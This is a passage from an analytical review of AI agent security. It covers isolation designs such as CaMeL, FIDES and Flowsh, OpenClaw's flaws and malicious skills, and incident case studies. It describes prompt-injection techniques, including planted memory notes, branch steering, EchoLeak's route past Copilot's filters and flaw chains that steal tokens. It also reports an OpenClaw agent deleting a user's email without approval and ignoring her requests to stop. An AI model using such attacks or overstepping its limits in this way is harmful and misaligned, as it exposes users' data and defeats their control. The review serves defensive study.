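CaMeL does worse on open-ended tasks than the 77% suggests. *DRIFT* (2025) compares agents on six AgentDojo tasks that require changes of plan. An undefended agent completed 25.7%, the DRIFT system 17.8%, and CaMeL none. On AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed nothing with any of four models, although no attack succeeded either. Hao Li led both studies, and DRIFT competes with CaMeL, but the results follow from CaMeL's design. If a user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an email, CaMeL writes its program before reading the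 email, so the program can't contain the right steps. Neither comparison included FIDES, which can revise its plan.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of redesign. Many commercial agents ask for approval before any consequential action, but benchmarks let the undefended agent act without asking. They instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without needing approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid violating them, completed 59.1%.

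Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user could endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. With o4-mini, the total number of approvals on AgentDojo fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, while the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. However, an endorsement carries more risk than an approval, because if the user overlooks a malicious eleventh item, the agent can act on it without asking again. The experiment assumed that users would catch every attack and did not test whether real people do.

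### Agents that click and run commands

CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". A computer-use agent mostly clicks and types. It usually has to look at the screen before each step, so isolating its planner might seem impossible.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) isolates the planner from the screen by having it write a long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and its answers determine which branch the program follows. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Two of CaMeL's creators worked on the study, and three of its nine authors work for the company AI Sequrity, so they are not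 neutral about the approach.

On 109 tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the isolated version succeeded on its first attempt 28% of the time and at least once in five attempts 57% of the time. The 57% figure is an upper bound because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. It is also less relevant to real accounts, where four failed attempts could leave unwanted changes. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

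Isolation prevented attackers from adding actions to the program, but attackers could still influence which branch it followed, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, many plans include a step to dismiss cookie banners, and an advertisement disguised as a banner got the agent to click through to an attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both. The researchers had left out CaMeL's policies, which, like a monitor's rules, are hard to apply to clicks.

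Commands are easier to check than clicks, because their effects on files and network connections are visible to the operating system. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line. It records which files and websites a command uses and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command ends, then checks them against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be recalled afterwards. The labels stay attached to the files, so a stranger's text keeps its label even if the agent saves it and reads it again the next day.

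The team, again mostly from Microsoft, tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times. Their attack tests assumed that once an injection reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injections. In a permissive sandbox with no approvals, the agent completed 94.1% of the ordinary runs, and all 51 attacks succeeded. With Flowsh, it completed 58.8% of the ordinary runs, and none of 40 attacks succeeded. The attack counts differ because the researchers excluded runs in which the injection never reached a model. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers wrote the tasks, attacks and labels themselves.

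Two other papers propose changes to make CaMeL suitable for companies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a simpler language made for security, because features such as exceptions make programs hard to analyse. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. Neither paper provides evidence about how CaMeL performs in daily use.

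### What separation does not protect

An injection can still mislead people. If a hostile email makes the quarantined model write that the roofer has a new bank account, CaMeL can deliver that summary to the user without breaking any rule. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. FIDES could require a message's contents to be trusted as well as its recipient, but the assistant could then never send anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

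An agent can also leak private information without sending any of it. Suppose a program opens a public web page only if a private email mentions a lawsuit. The request contains nothing from the email, but the page's owner can infer from the visit that the email mentions a lawsuit. The CaMeL paper demonstrates this kind of leak in its own system, and another through errors that an attacker can trigger. Costa and colleagues accept a similar weakness in FIDES. To rule it out, they would have to more or less forbid an agent to use any publicly visible tool after reading anything private.

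All of these systems depend on correct labels. They normally treat the user's words as trusted, so text she copies from a hostile website into her request becomes trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a missing label also counts as trusted. A developer who connects a new tool and forgets to label its results would create a vulnerability that no later check could detect.

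*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect a group of connected agents, because an injection that one agent reads can influence what another does. Presumably the second agent's planner treats the first agent's message like a user's request.

### A security ceiling or a limit on tasks

Kim and colleagues grouped the Flowsh runs by the data each task required, and the results show where separation has drawbacks. Their ideal approver rejected every action that an attack had influenced and allowed all others.

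| Data the task required | Completed without approvals | Completed with an ideal approver |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Some untrusted, none confidential | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted and some confidential | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

Separation caused no failures in the first two groups. Without approvals, 21 runs failed, all on tasks that combined strangers' text with private information, as most of a mail assistant's tasks do. With approvals, the agent completed many of these tasks, and it needed only 1.2 approvals per completed task. The permissive sandbox would need 6.7 if a person had to approve every action that the sandbox could not guarantee was safe. But real users tire of such requests and will not judge them as well as the ideal approver.

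Better models should reduce some of the losses. FIDES with GPT-4o often failed because the model confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily, and o1 made these mistakes less often. Costa and colleagues estimate that a perfect model could complete every task in which the sequence of actions does not depend on what the agent reads. By their count, though, about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks do not meet that condition.

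A better planner is not enough for those tasks, because someone or something has to decide whether a stranger's text may determine an action. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a system which blocks all influence from an email will ignore even a genuine approval. The designer can accept this, ask a person to decide, or let the email influence the action, which brings back the security ceiling for that action.

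Redesign therefore removes the ceiling on security for actions that the user's request determines, provided that the labels and policies are right. For other actions, it mostly replaces that ceiling with a limit on what the agent can do alone. A user who asks the mail assistant to send Tom a summary of her unread mail gives up very little, since her request fixes both the action and the recipient. If she asks it to deal with whatever has come in, a secure version will have to keep asking her what to do or leave much of the work undone.

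## What is observed in deployed agents

The redesigned agents in the last section are mostly research systems, but OpenClaw, which many people installed in 2026, has the full core design. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project called Clawdbot, and it got its present name in January 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) described its adoption as rapid. Its code, documentation and known flaws are public, so outsiders can study it more closely than most commercial agents.

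### How OpenClaw works

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces how OpenClaw handles a message that a user sends through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Slack. An adapter for that app checks whether the sender may use the agent, then passes the message to the gateway, the program that connects all the other parts. The gateway starts the agent loop, which sends a prompt to the model the user has chosen. If the model calls for a command, the gateway forwards the call to a process on the user's computer, which runs the command.

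The prompt also contains skills and memory. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular job. Users can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub, and OpenClaw treats the skills' text as if the agent's owner had written it.

An agent's memory, made up of earlier conversations and saved notes, lets it remember what the user likes, but also lets an injection outlast the session in which the agent read it. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example with two planted notes. The first is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The second is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Neither looks dangerous alone, but together they cause the agent to leak the data the next time it prepares a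 financial report.

OpenClaw keeps its credentials on the computer where it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance found tokens and keys in unencrypted files. By September 2026, many were in local databases, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*. The developers recommend file permissions that admit only the owner's account. These keep out the computer's other users, but the agent normally runs under the owner's account too. IMDA warns that the agent can read its own stored credentials unless the owner turns on the sandbox, so a hijacked agent could leak them as well as use them.

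### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's security model assumes one trusted operator per gateway. Everyone who can message the agent shares all of its authority, so two people who distrust each other need separate installations. By July 2026, OpenClaw's developers had widened the model to include a team whose members trust each other. One consequence, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, is that an agent outside the sandbox can by default read every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. An email that hijacks one person's assistant could therefore expose the whole team's conversations.

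The default settings are fairly strict about who can give the agent orders. A stranger who messages it usually receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. But once the agent is working, it can run commands on the owner's computer without asking, and the sandbox is optional. The developers describe this as intentional for a personal assistant. Pairing does not stop strangers from reaching the agent through the emails and web pages it reads.

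In their documentation as of May 2026, OpenClaw's developers wrote that "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup." They advised users to start with the smallest access that works, assume that the model can be manipulated, and limit the damage it could then do. Advocates of layered controls give much the same advice, but OpenClaw leaves most of the layers for the owner to set up.

### The 470 advisories

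Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw in a program and usually its fix) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. People had filed 73 by 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 more by mid-April. They sorted the flaws by the part of the system affected, and worked out which stages of an attack each part could be useful in. They then examined the code changes in selected patches to find the causes.

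| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Adapters for chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools, including files and the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's prompt | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

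The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

The paper's detailed breakdown by type matches the first 190 advisories. Of the 35 flaws in chat adapters, 13 let people bypass the list of approved senders. Several adapters checked a display name or username, which users can change, even though the service also provided a permanent identifier. On one service, a stranger could gain access by changing their display name to "alice" if the agent's owner had approved Alice. Another 10 involved missing or faulty checks that a message came from the chat service, and the other 12 leaked information or let outside text into the prompt.

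Of 30 flaws in the handling of files and processes, 8 let a file path escape its permitted folder, 7 let requests get around blocks on internal network addresses, 7 let someone exhaust the computer's resources, and 8 let unchecked text into scripts that run with high privileges.

The command filter failed because it identified commands by their text, which the operating system's shell can interpret differently. In February, developers patched three flaws that each arose from this mismatch in a different way. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden commands would not have solved the problem. They recommend interpreting commands as the shell would, or running approved programs without a shell. The same problem could affect any reference monitor that misinterprets the actions it checks.

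### How three flaws combined

Some flaws were much worse together than their individual ratings suggested. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed one chain from three patches:

1. The code for sending messages accepted any address for the gateway, so OpenClaw could connect to a server that an attacker controlled.
2. One of the agent's tools accepted any address too. OpenClaw sent its access token when it connected, so a manipulated model could hand the attacker the token with a single tool call.
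3. The gateway let anyone with that token change the list of approved commands. The attacker could add a command of their own, and OpenClaw would run it on the user's computer.

The advisories behind this chain were rated moderate or high. Each part of OpenClaw applied its own trust rules, and nothing checked the whole route from the model's output to the command. The developers have patched all three flaws, but separate patches do not prevent a similar chain elsewhere. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy boundary that checks the source of each request and the action requested. This would work like a reference monitor, and developers could add it without changing the core design.

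### Ordinary bugs and the core design

Most of the 470 flaws could have occurred in any program that accepts messages, opens files and runs commands. Programmers know how to fix them, and some of the patches only removed a few lines. Counted generously, 40 of the flaws (8.5%) come from the core design. That count includes everything under prompts, skills and messages between agents, even though some of those flaws were ordinary bugs in how OpenClaw installs plugins.

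However, the advisories leave out prompt injection that uses only the permissions an agent already has, which is the most important attack here. OpenClaw's developers normally close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or the sandbox. A hostile email that makes the mail assistant forward a contract doesn't bypass any of these, because the assistant already has permission to send mail. The rule is reasonable for a list of bugs, since no ordinary patch would fix this problem, but it means the 8.5% figure doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from the design.

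The core design can also make an ordinary bug more dangerous, though neither of the following cases required a redesign to fix. The chain of three flaws could start with a tool call, so someone who could inject a prompt might not need any other access. In another case, rated high severity in the vulnerability database OSV, the agent could change settings that only its owner should control. The developers had blocked a list of dangerous changes. In April, they replaced it with a short list of permitted ones, reasoning that the model is not a trusted party.

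The number of advisories partly reflects how hard people looked. One company, AISLE, found 15 of the first 73 with its own AI system, which it had an interest in promoting. The command filter had the most flaws in February but ranked third by April, although its total had risen from 46 to 77. IMDA also cites a count of over 400 OpenClaw entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws by late April. More than 100 were rated high severity and more than 10 critical. Many of these entries probably describe the same flaws as the advisories, so adding the two totals would double-count them.

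### Exposed installations

An attacker who can control the gateway directly does not need a prompt injection. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts only local connections by default. Owners can expose it to the internet by changing a setting, and the project's ready-made container images expose it by default.

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations vary widely. Around the time of the renaming in January 2026, researchers found hundreds that required no login, according to rekt.news. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026), a secondary report on flaws that the security company Cyera disclosed in April, later put the number of publicly accessible servers at about 245,000.

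A stranger could not necessarily take over all 245,000 agents in the larger figure. A reachable gateway may still require a token, as OpenClaw's does by default. One of the flaws Cyera reported let attackers write files outside the sandbox, but only if they could already act inside it. Scans may also include decoys or count the same installation twice, so a total is hard to interpret without the scan's date and method.

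### Malicious skills

IMDA reports that Koi Security, a subsidiary of Palo Alto Networks, scanned ClawHub and found 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* puts the later total at roughly 20% of the registry, which implies that ClawHub had about 4,000 skills. The campaign mainly targeted the plaintext credentials that OpenClaw stored. Koi sells security software and Auth0 sells identity software, so both benefit from concern about such attacks.

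Cisco, another seller of security products, reported that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). This is not another estimate of the malicious share, because a vulnerable skill may be the careless work of an honest developer.

One malicious skill in Suwansathit and colleagues' analysis claimed to provide financial data but had no financial functions. Its instructions told the agent that the user first had to install a helper program, which was malware. The agent would pass this on as ordinary setup advice, and the user would run the program. OpenClaw's command filter could not stop the malware because the user, not the agent, ran it.

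People have long hidden malware in downloads, and a registry can fight it by reviewing submissions and signing approved files. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend both, along with labels that mark third-party text for the model. The labels would address the part of the problem that comes from the core design, where a stranger's instructions reach the model with the owner's authority, but the model would still have to act on the labels. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported further malicious skills, including two that stole information from Macs (*Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*).

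### Why there is no attack rate

The most useful figure would be how often attackers successfully misuse an agent in ordinary use. If attackers succeed *n* times against *N* agents over *t* months, the monthly rate is

*n* / (*N* × *t*).

None of the counts above gives *n*. The advisories list flaws, the scans cover reachable servers, and the registry searches cover malicious uploads. A flaw may never be exploited, and a single malicious skill could infect thousands of computers. Successful attacks are also easy to miss. Microsoft warns that an attacker with an agent's credentials can work through normal interfaces, so the activity often looks like legitimate automation.

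The number of agents, *N*, is uncertain too, because people run OpenClaw on their own machines. Wang and colleagues cite over 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, but people can star a project without running it. Fort wrote in February, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, that millions of people were running it. If the number were anywhere between 245,000 and 2 million, even a perfect count of successful attacks would leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about eight.

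Data on how organisations authenticate their agents and limit those agents' access would help show whether OpenClaw's problems are typical. CyberArk's figure on how organisations define privileged identities covers neither.

### What isolation protects

In February 2026, Microsoft advised organisations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and considered ordinary personal and work computers unsuitable for running it. For anyone who still wanted to try OpenClaw, Microsoft recommended using a separate physical or virtual machine, dedicated accounts with few privileges, and only non-sensitive data. It also advised monitoring OpenClaw and expecting to rebuild the machine regularly. Microsoft recommended its own products for many of these steps, but the basic advice does not depend on them.

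IMDA's May guidance is similar but more open to experiments. It suggests using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one powerful agent, and requiring human approval for payments and other irreversible actions. Software outside the agent should enforce that approval, because a model can stop following an instruction in its prompt or bypass it. The off switch, the logs and the limits on network traffic should also be outside the agent's control. IMDA adds that a basic container may not isolate an agent adequately, because it shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine. Owners should test the restrictions by asking the agent to do something forbidden. Microsoft and other companies contributed to the guidance.

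For the mail assistant, a separate machine is only part of the protection:

| Where the assistant runs | What a hijacked assistant can reach | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Her own computer, with her accounts | Her files and all connected accounts | Nothing |
| A separate machine, with her accounts | All connected accounts and any files she copied over | Help with files and programs on her own computer |
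| A separate machine, with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data | Only the dedicated accounts and their data | Help with her real inbox, calendar and payments |

The second arrangement would keep malware away from her computer, but a hostile email could still make the assistant forward the contract. The third would protect the contract because the assistant would never have it. She could forward selected emails to the assistant's own mailbox for a summary, but the assistant could not manage her inbox or reply from her address.

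Microsoft's full advice is therefore closer to a redesign than to a retrofit. The agent's code stays the same, but the agent no longer has standing access to the user's accounts. A personal assistant is less useful without that access, but riskier with it. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that giving an agent more access makes it "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous.

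Microsoft suggests backing up the agent's working files without its credentials, so that the owner can restore them when rebuilding the machine after an attack. If an injection had reached the agent's memory before the backup was made, restoring the files could bring the injection back. The owner would need to inspect the saved notes or use an older copy.

### OpenClaw in late 2026

OpenClaw has added safeguards since the start of the year. Version 2.0, released in August, moved sessions into a database and added shared cloud sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). TechSpot lists several security changes. Users can enter a secret without putting it into the chat or the model's prompt, and they can see where a plugin came from before installing it. An optional connection to the password manager 1Password can act as a credential broker. A one-time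 approval for an automated task expires if the task's behaviour changes.

OpenClaw 2.0's sandbox is still off by default, and its new local store for secrets is not encrypted at rest, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

A later audit suggests that the code has improved. The security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own announcement, reports that the developers fixed everything that needed action. The audit was part of an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI supports the foundation that runs OpenClaw. The result is encouraging, but one audit is not directly comparable with months of reports from many researchers.

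Some of the underlying problems were familiar. Permissions sometimes failed to carry over from one step of an agent's request to the next, and some checks examined something other than what the agent later used. The auditors also noted that long tasks could continue after the owner had withdrawn access. These are faults in how OpenClaw enforces its policies, so developers can repair them without a redesign.

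The developers have also become more optimistic about models. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* now calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence. It cites the low success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, although participants still attacked that model successfully in about a third of the scenarios. The developers acknowledge that attackers who adapt can still succeed, and recommend firm limits wherever the possible damage would be unacceptable.

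By November, OpenClaw's *Security* described the default settings as "conservative". That is fair for the rules about who can contact the agent, but much less so for what the agent can do, because by default an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across different conversations and services. In the same month, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described major security challenges.

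OpenClaw's developers recommend having a separate agent with few tools read incoming mail and pass a summary to the main agent. This resembles Willison's two-model pattern, except that his privileged model never reads free text from the quarantined one. In OpenClaw's version, an injection could survive in the summary and reach the agent that has access to the user's accounts. The reader agent is also optional, and owners who keep the default settings do not get one.

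## Case reports of misused agent authority

Reports of particular incidents show how someone got into an agent, or how a researcher proved that it was possible, while advisories and scans show what an attacker could do. For each case, it is useful to ask what the agent could reach, how someone misused that access, which control was missing, and whether a retrofit control would have been enough.

If the core design of these agents puts a ceiling on their security, there should be incidents in which an attacker misused an agent's authority using only text that the agent read, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

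### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had given Drift OAuth tokens to access Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and spent about ten days copying data out of Salesforce accounts. They searched the records for further credentials, such as cloud access keys. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated, thought more than 700 organisations might be affected.

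Investigators from Google's Mandiant found that the attackers had entered Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier and later reached Drift's cloud environment, where they took the tokens. The attackers did not have to fool the chat agent, because requests made with the tokens looked to Salesforce like requests from Drift.

The missing control was a restriction on who could use the tokens. Okta, which sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in the story, reported that the attackers also tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This restriction is a retrofit control, since it required no change to the agent. Binding each token to a key might also have worked, but the attackers were already inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have taken the keys too. Short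 token lifetimes would have had the same weakness if the attackers could keep collecting fresh tokens.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and people mostly watch, opened in January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, researchers at Wiz, a company that sells tools for finding cloud security mistakes, found that anyone could read and change the site's main database. The web page contained a database key, which is normal for that type of database, but Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what someone with the key can see. The database held about 1.5 million API tokens for agents' accounts, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, a few of which contained keys to other services. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of Wiz reporting it.

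Wiz found a misconfigured Moltbook database that exposed agents' tokens. Anyone who took a token could have posted as that agent, and Wiz confirmed that it could edit existing posts. Since thousands of agents read those posts, editing them would have been an efficient way to spread prompt injections. Some commentary treats Moltbook as a case of attackers acting as trusted agents, but Wiz's findings show only that attackers could have done so. The tokens controlled only Moltbook accounts and gave no direct access to the mailboxes or computers of the agents' owners.

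Access rules on the database would have prevented the exposure, and any website with user accounts needs them. The involvement of agents mainly increased the potential harm, because a person who reads a tampered post is less likely than an agent to do what it says.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that let a stranger use a single email to extract some of a user's private information through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails, files and chats, so it could read most of what the user could read at work. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the stranger's email along with genuine documents. The text of the email could then induce Copilot to put private information in the web address of an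 image. The user's browser sent the information to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the user having to click on anything.

Copilot's layers of defence included an injection classifier, a filter for outside links, and a browser rule limiting where images could come from. Aim's researchers got past all of them by wording the email as advice to its human recipient, using a link format that the filter missed, and sending the request through a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed. The layers were of different kinds, as good layering requires, but each had a gap, and an attacker could study them one at a time. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it knew of no affected customers.

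Christodorescu and colleagues describe a related attack on the same product in which the user did have to click. A hostile message made Copilot search for private data and hide it in a link using invisible characters. The researchers suggest removing such characters and requiring human approval whenever Copilot accesses sensitive data. Removing the characters is easy, but requiring approval would make Copilot tiresome to use, since reading people's email is a large part of what it does.

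Both controls are retrofits, as was Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak. Blocking a route for data to leave limits what an attacker can achieve, but it does not stop the model from following the instructions in the email. An attacker who could no longer extract a contract might still be able to make Copilot give the user a false answer about it.

### Eleven attacks on commercial agents

Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven case studies of flaws that people demonstrated in real products, including the Copilot attack that involves a click. They name the classical security principles that each flaw violated. One of the researchers, Johann Rehberger, found several of the flaws himself.

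All eleven cases broke secure information flow, the principle that sensitive information should not reach untrusted places. Christodorescu and colleagues also apply it to agents that act on instructions of unknown origin. Six cases broke least privilege. Four broke complete mediation, which requires a check on every request. Three broke tamper resistance, which requires that nothing untrusted can alter the protective parts of a system. One case involved the last principle, the human weak link, which is a reminder to design for people who make mistakes.

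| Product | What the attack achieved | Principles broken besides information flow | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation | Remove hidden characters; ask before sensitive access |
| Devin (first case) | Put the agent's whole file system online | Least privilege | Let the agent open only preset ports |
| ChatGPT for Mac | Planted a memory that leaked all later conversations | Tamper resistance | Check new memories; do not load outside images automatically |
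| Amp | Changed the agent's own settings to run hostile code | Tamper resistance | Settings that the agent cannot edit |
| DeepSeek | Stole a login token and took over the account | Complete mediation | Keep uploaded text apart from web code |
| Command-line tools | Sent control codes to the user's terminal | Complete mediation | Remove the codes from the model's output |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in site | None | Sandboxing or tracking of information flow |
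| Devin (second case) | Leaked secrets | Least privilege | Block unknown servers; deny access to secret files by default |
| Cursor | Leaked secrets and personal files | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance | Limit the agent to the current project |
| Claude Code | Leaked API keys through a permitted command | Least privilege | Restrict where the command can connect |
| Computer-use agents | Ran a hostile command copied from a web page | Least privilege, human weak link | Ask before pasting from the browser into a terminal |

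Most of these flaws look like gaps in ordinary software, and none of the repairs requires a redesign. Claude Code already asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off approvals for the relevant tool or let the agent run without them. Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it could run without asking. Similarly, OpenClaw's agent could once change settings meant for its owner.

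In four of the cases (DeepSeek, Cursor, Claude Code and the second Devin attack), the attacker obtained a credential or could have. An attacker who has the credential no longer needs the agent. A broker that kept keys out of the agent's files would have protected some of these secrets, but not the other files that Cursor could read.

The attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, is harder to dismiss as a bug. A user asked it to look into an issue on GitHub. A link in the issue led to the attacker's page, which directed the agent to another site where the user was already logged in. The agent opened the settings page there, copied the user's personal details and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page. No tool was faulty, since a browser agent needs to be able to open pages, copy and paste.

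Christodorescu and colleagues reject asking the user to confirm every page visit, because the user may lack the expertise or patience to judge. They prefer sandboxing or information-flow control, but consider making these reliable for models an open problem. A simpler retrofit, limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task, would have stopped this attack. It would not help if the task needed both the stranger's page and the logged-in account.

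The researchers are cautious even about the controls that exist. A safe list of ports may depend on the task, and the fix for ChatGPT's memory flaw, which checks addresses before ChatGPT connects to them, only makes data harder to leak. They would add better ways to separate instructions from data and to limit privileges, which are also aims of the redesigns.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of Binance's AI tools helped them. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

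*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report on the five-month attack. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they used a recruitment platform to approach another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews for a job at a nonexistent company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

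On 20 October, the attackers used his computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Workbrew's *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026) adds that one of the two developers was the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June. A token from his machine let the attackers deploy the program that emptied the wallets. (Workbrew sells managed software installation, which it recommends as the remedy.)

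Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the Binance hack was new because the victim, rather than the attacker, had AI. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other steps, including a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter and an overly broad deployment permission, and said "None of it required a model". He called it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore makes software that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to attacks that begin with fake interviews, but his point about the AI tool doesn't obviously help sell that software.

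How much the tool mattered is unclear, because neither Constantin nor Workbrew explains what it could reach or what the attackers did with it. Suppose they gave it instructions from the second engineer's computer. If the tool could enter machines that the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy of Hardy's kind, and checking his permissions before each action would have blocked it. If he already had that access, the tool may only have saved the attackers some work, and the same check would have let them through. A second approval from a device they did not control might then have helped. Training the model to ignore instructions from strangers would not have helped in either case, because these would have arrived as the user's own. The attackers may instead have used a prompt injection, but nothing in these accounts indicates one.

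The controls that could have saved the most money were unrelated to AI. The thieves removed 233.46 million XRP from five wallets within four minutes. An hourly cap on what the signing service released would have limited the loss, whatever had happened to the engineers' computers. The cap could not be very low, because exchange customers expect to withdraw their money when they like. Binance has since introduced tighter controls on its wallet service and its employees' devices (Binance, 2026). It puts the total affected at about $6.34 billion, of which it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion (45%) by early November.

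### A deleted inbox

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had asked it to go through her inbox, suggest what to delete or archive, and wait for her approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent began deleting email without asking and kept going when she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

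According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary lost her instruction to wait. That fits the weakness Fei and colleagues studied, although in their experiments the problem was usually that the summary kept something false. One owner's account cannot establish the cause for certain, but it is clear enough which control was missing. She had only asked the model to wait for her approval, and no software enforced that request.

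Several retrofits would have prevented the damage or made it easy to undo. A monitor could have blocked every deletion that the user had not confirmed. A narrower token could have let the agent label messages but not delete them, leaving her to delete the labelled ones herself. She also needed a way to stop the agent that worked even if it did not read her messages.

### Which cases support a ceiling

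These cases involve three kinds of failure. The thefts at Salesloft, the exposure at Moltbook and the last step at Binance all involved stolen or unprotected secrets, and would have been just as bad if a simple program had held the tokens. They are good reasons to restrict where a credential works and how much it can do, but they are not evidence of a limit to how secure agents can be made.

Yue's agent deleted her mail through its own mistake. Her case shows that standing access is dangerous even when no one involved is hostile, and the agent could delete the mail only because the core design let it choose its own actions. But the conversation had included an instruction to wait. Better handling of long conversations, or a check in ordinary code, would have prevented the deletion.

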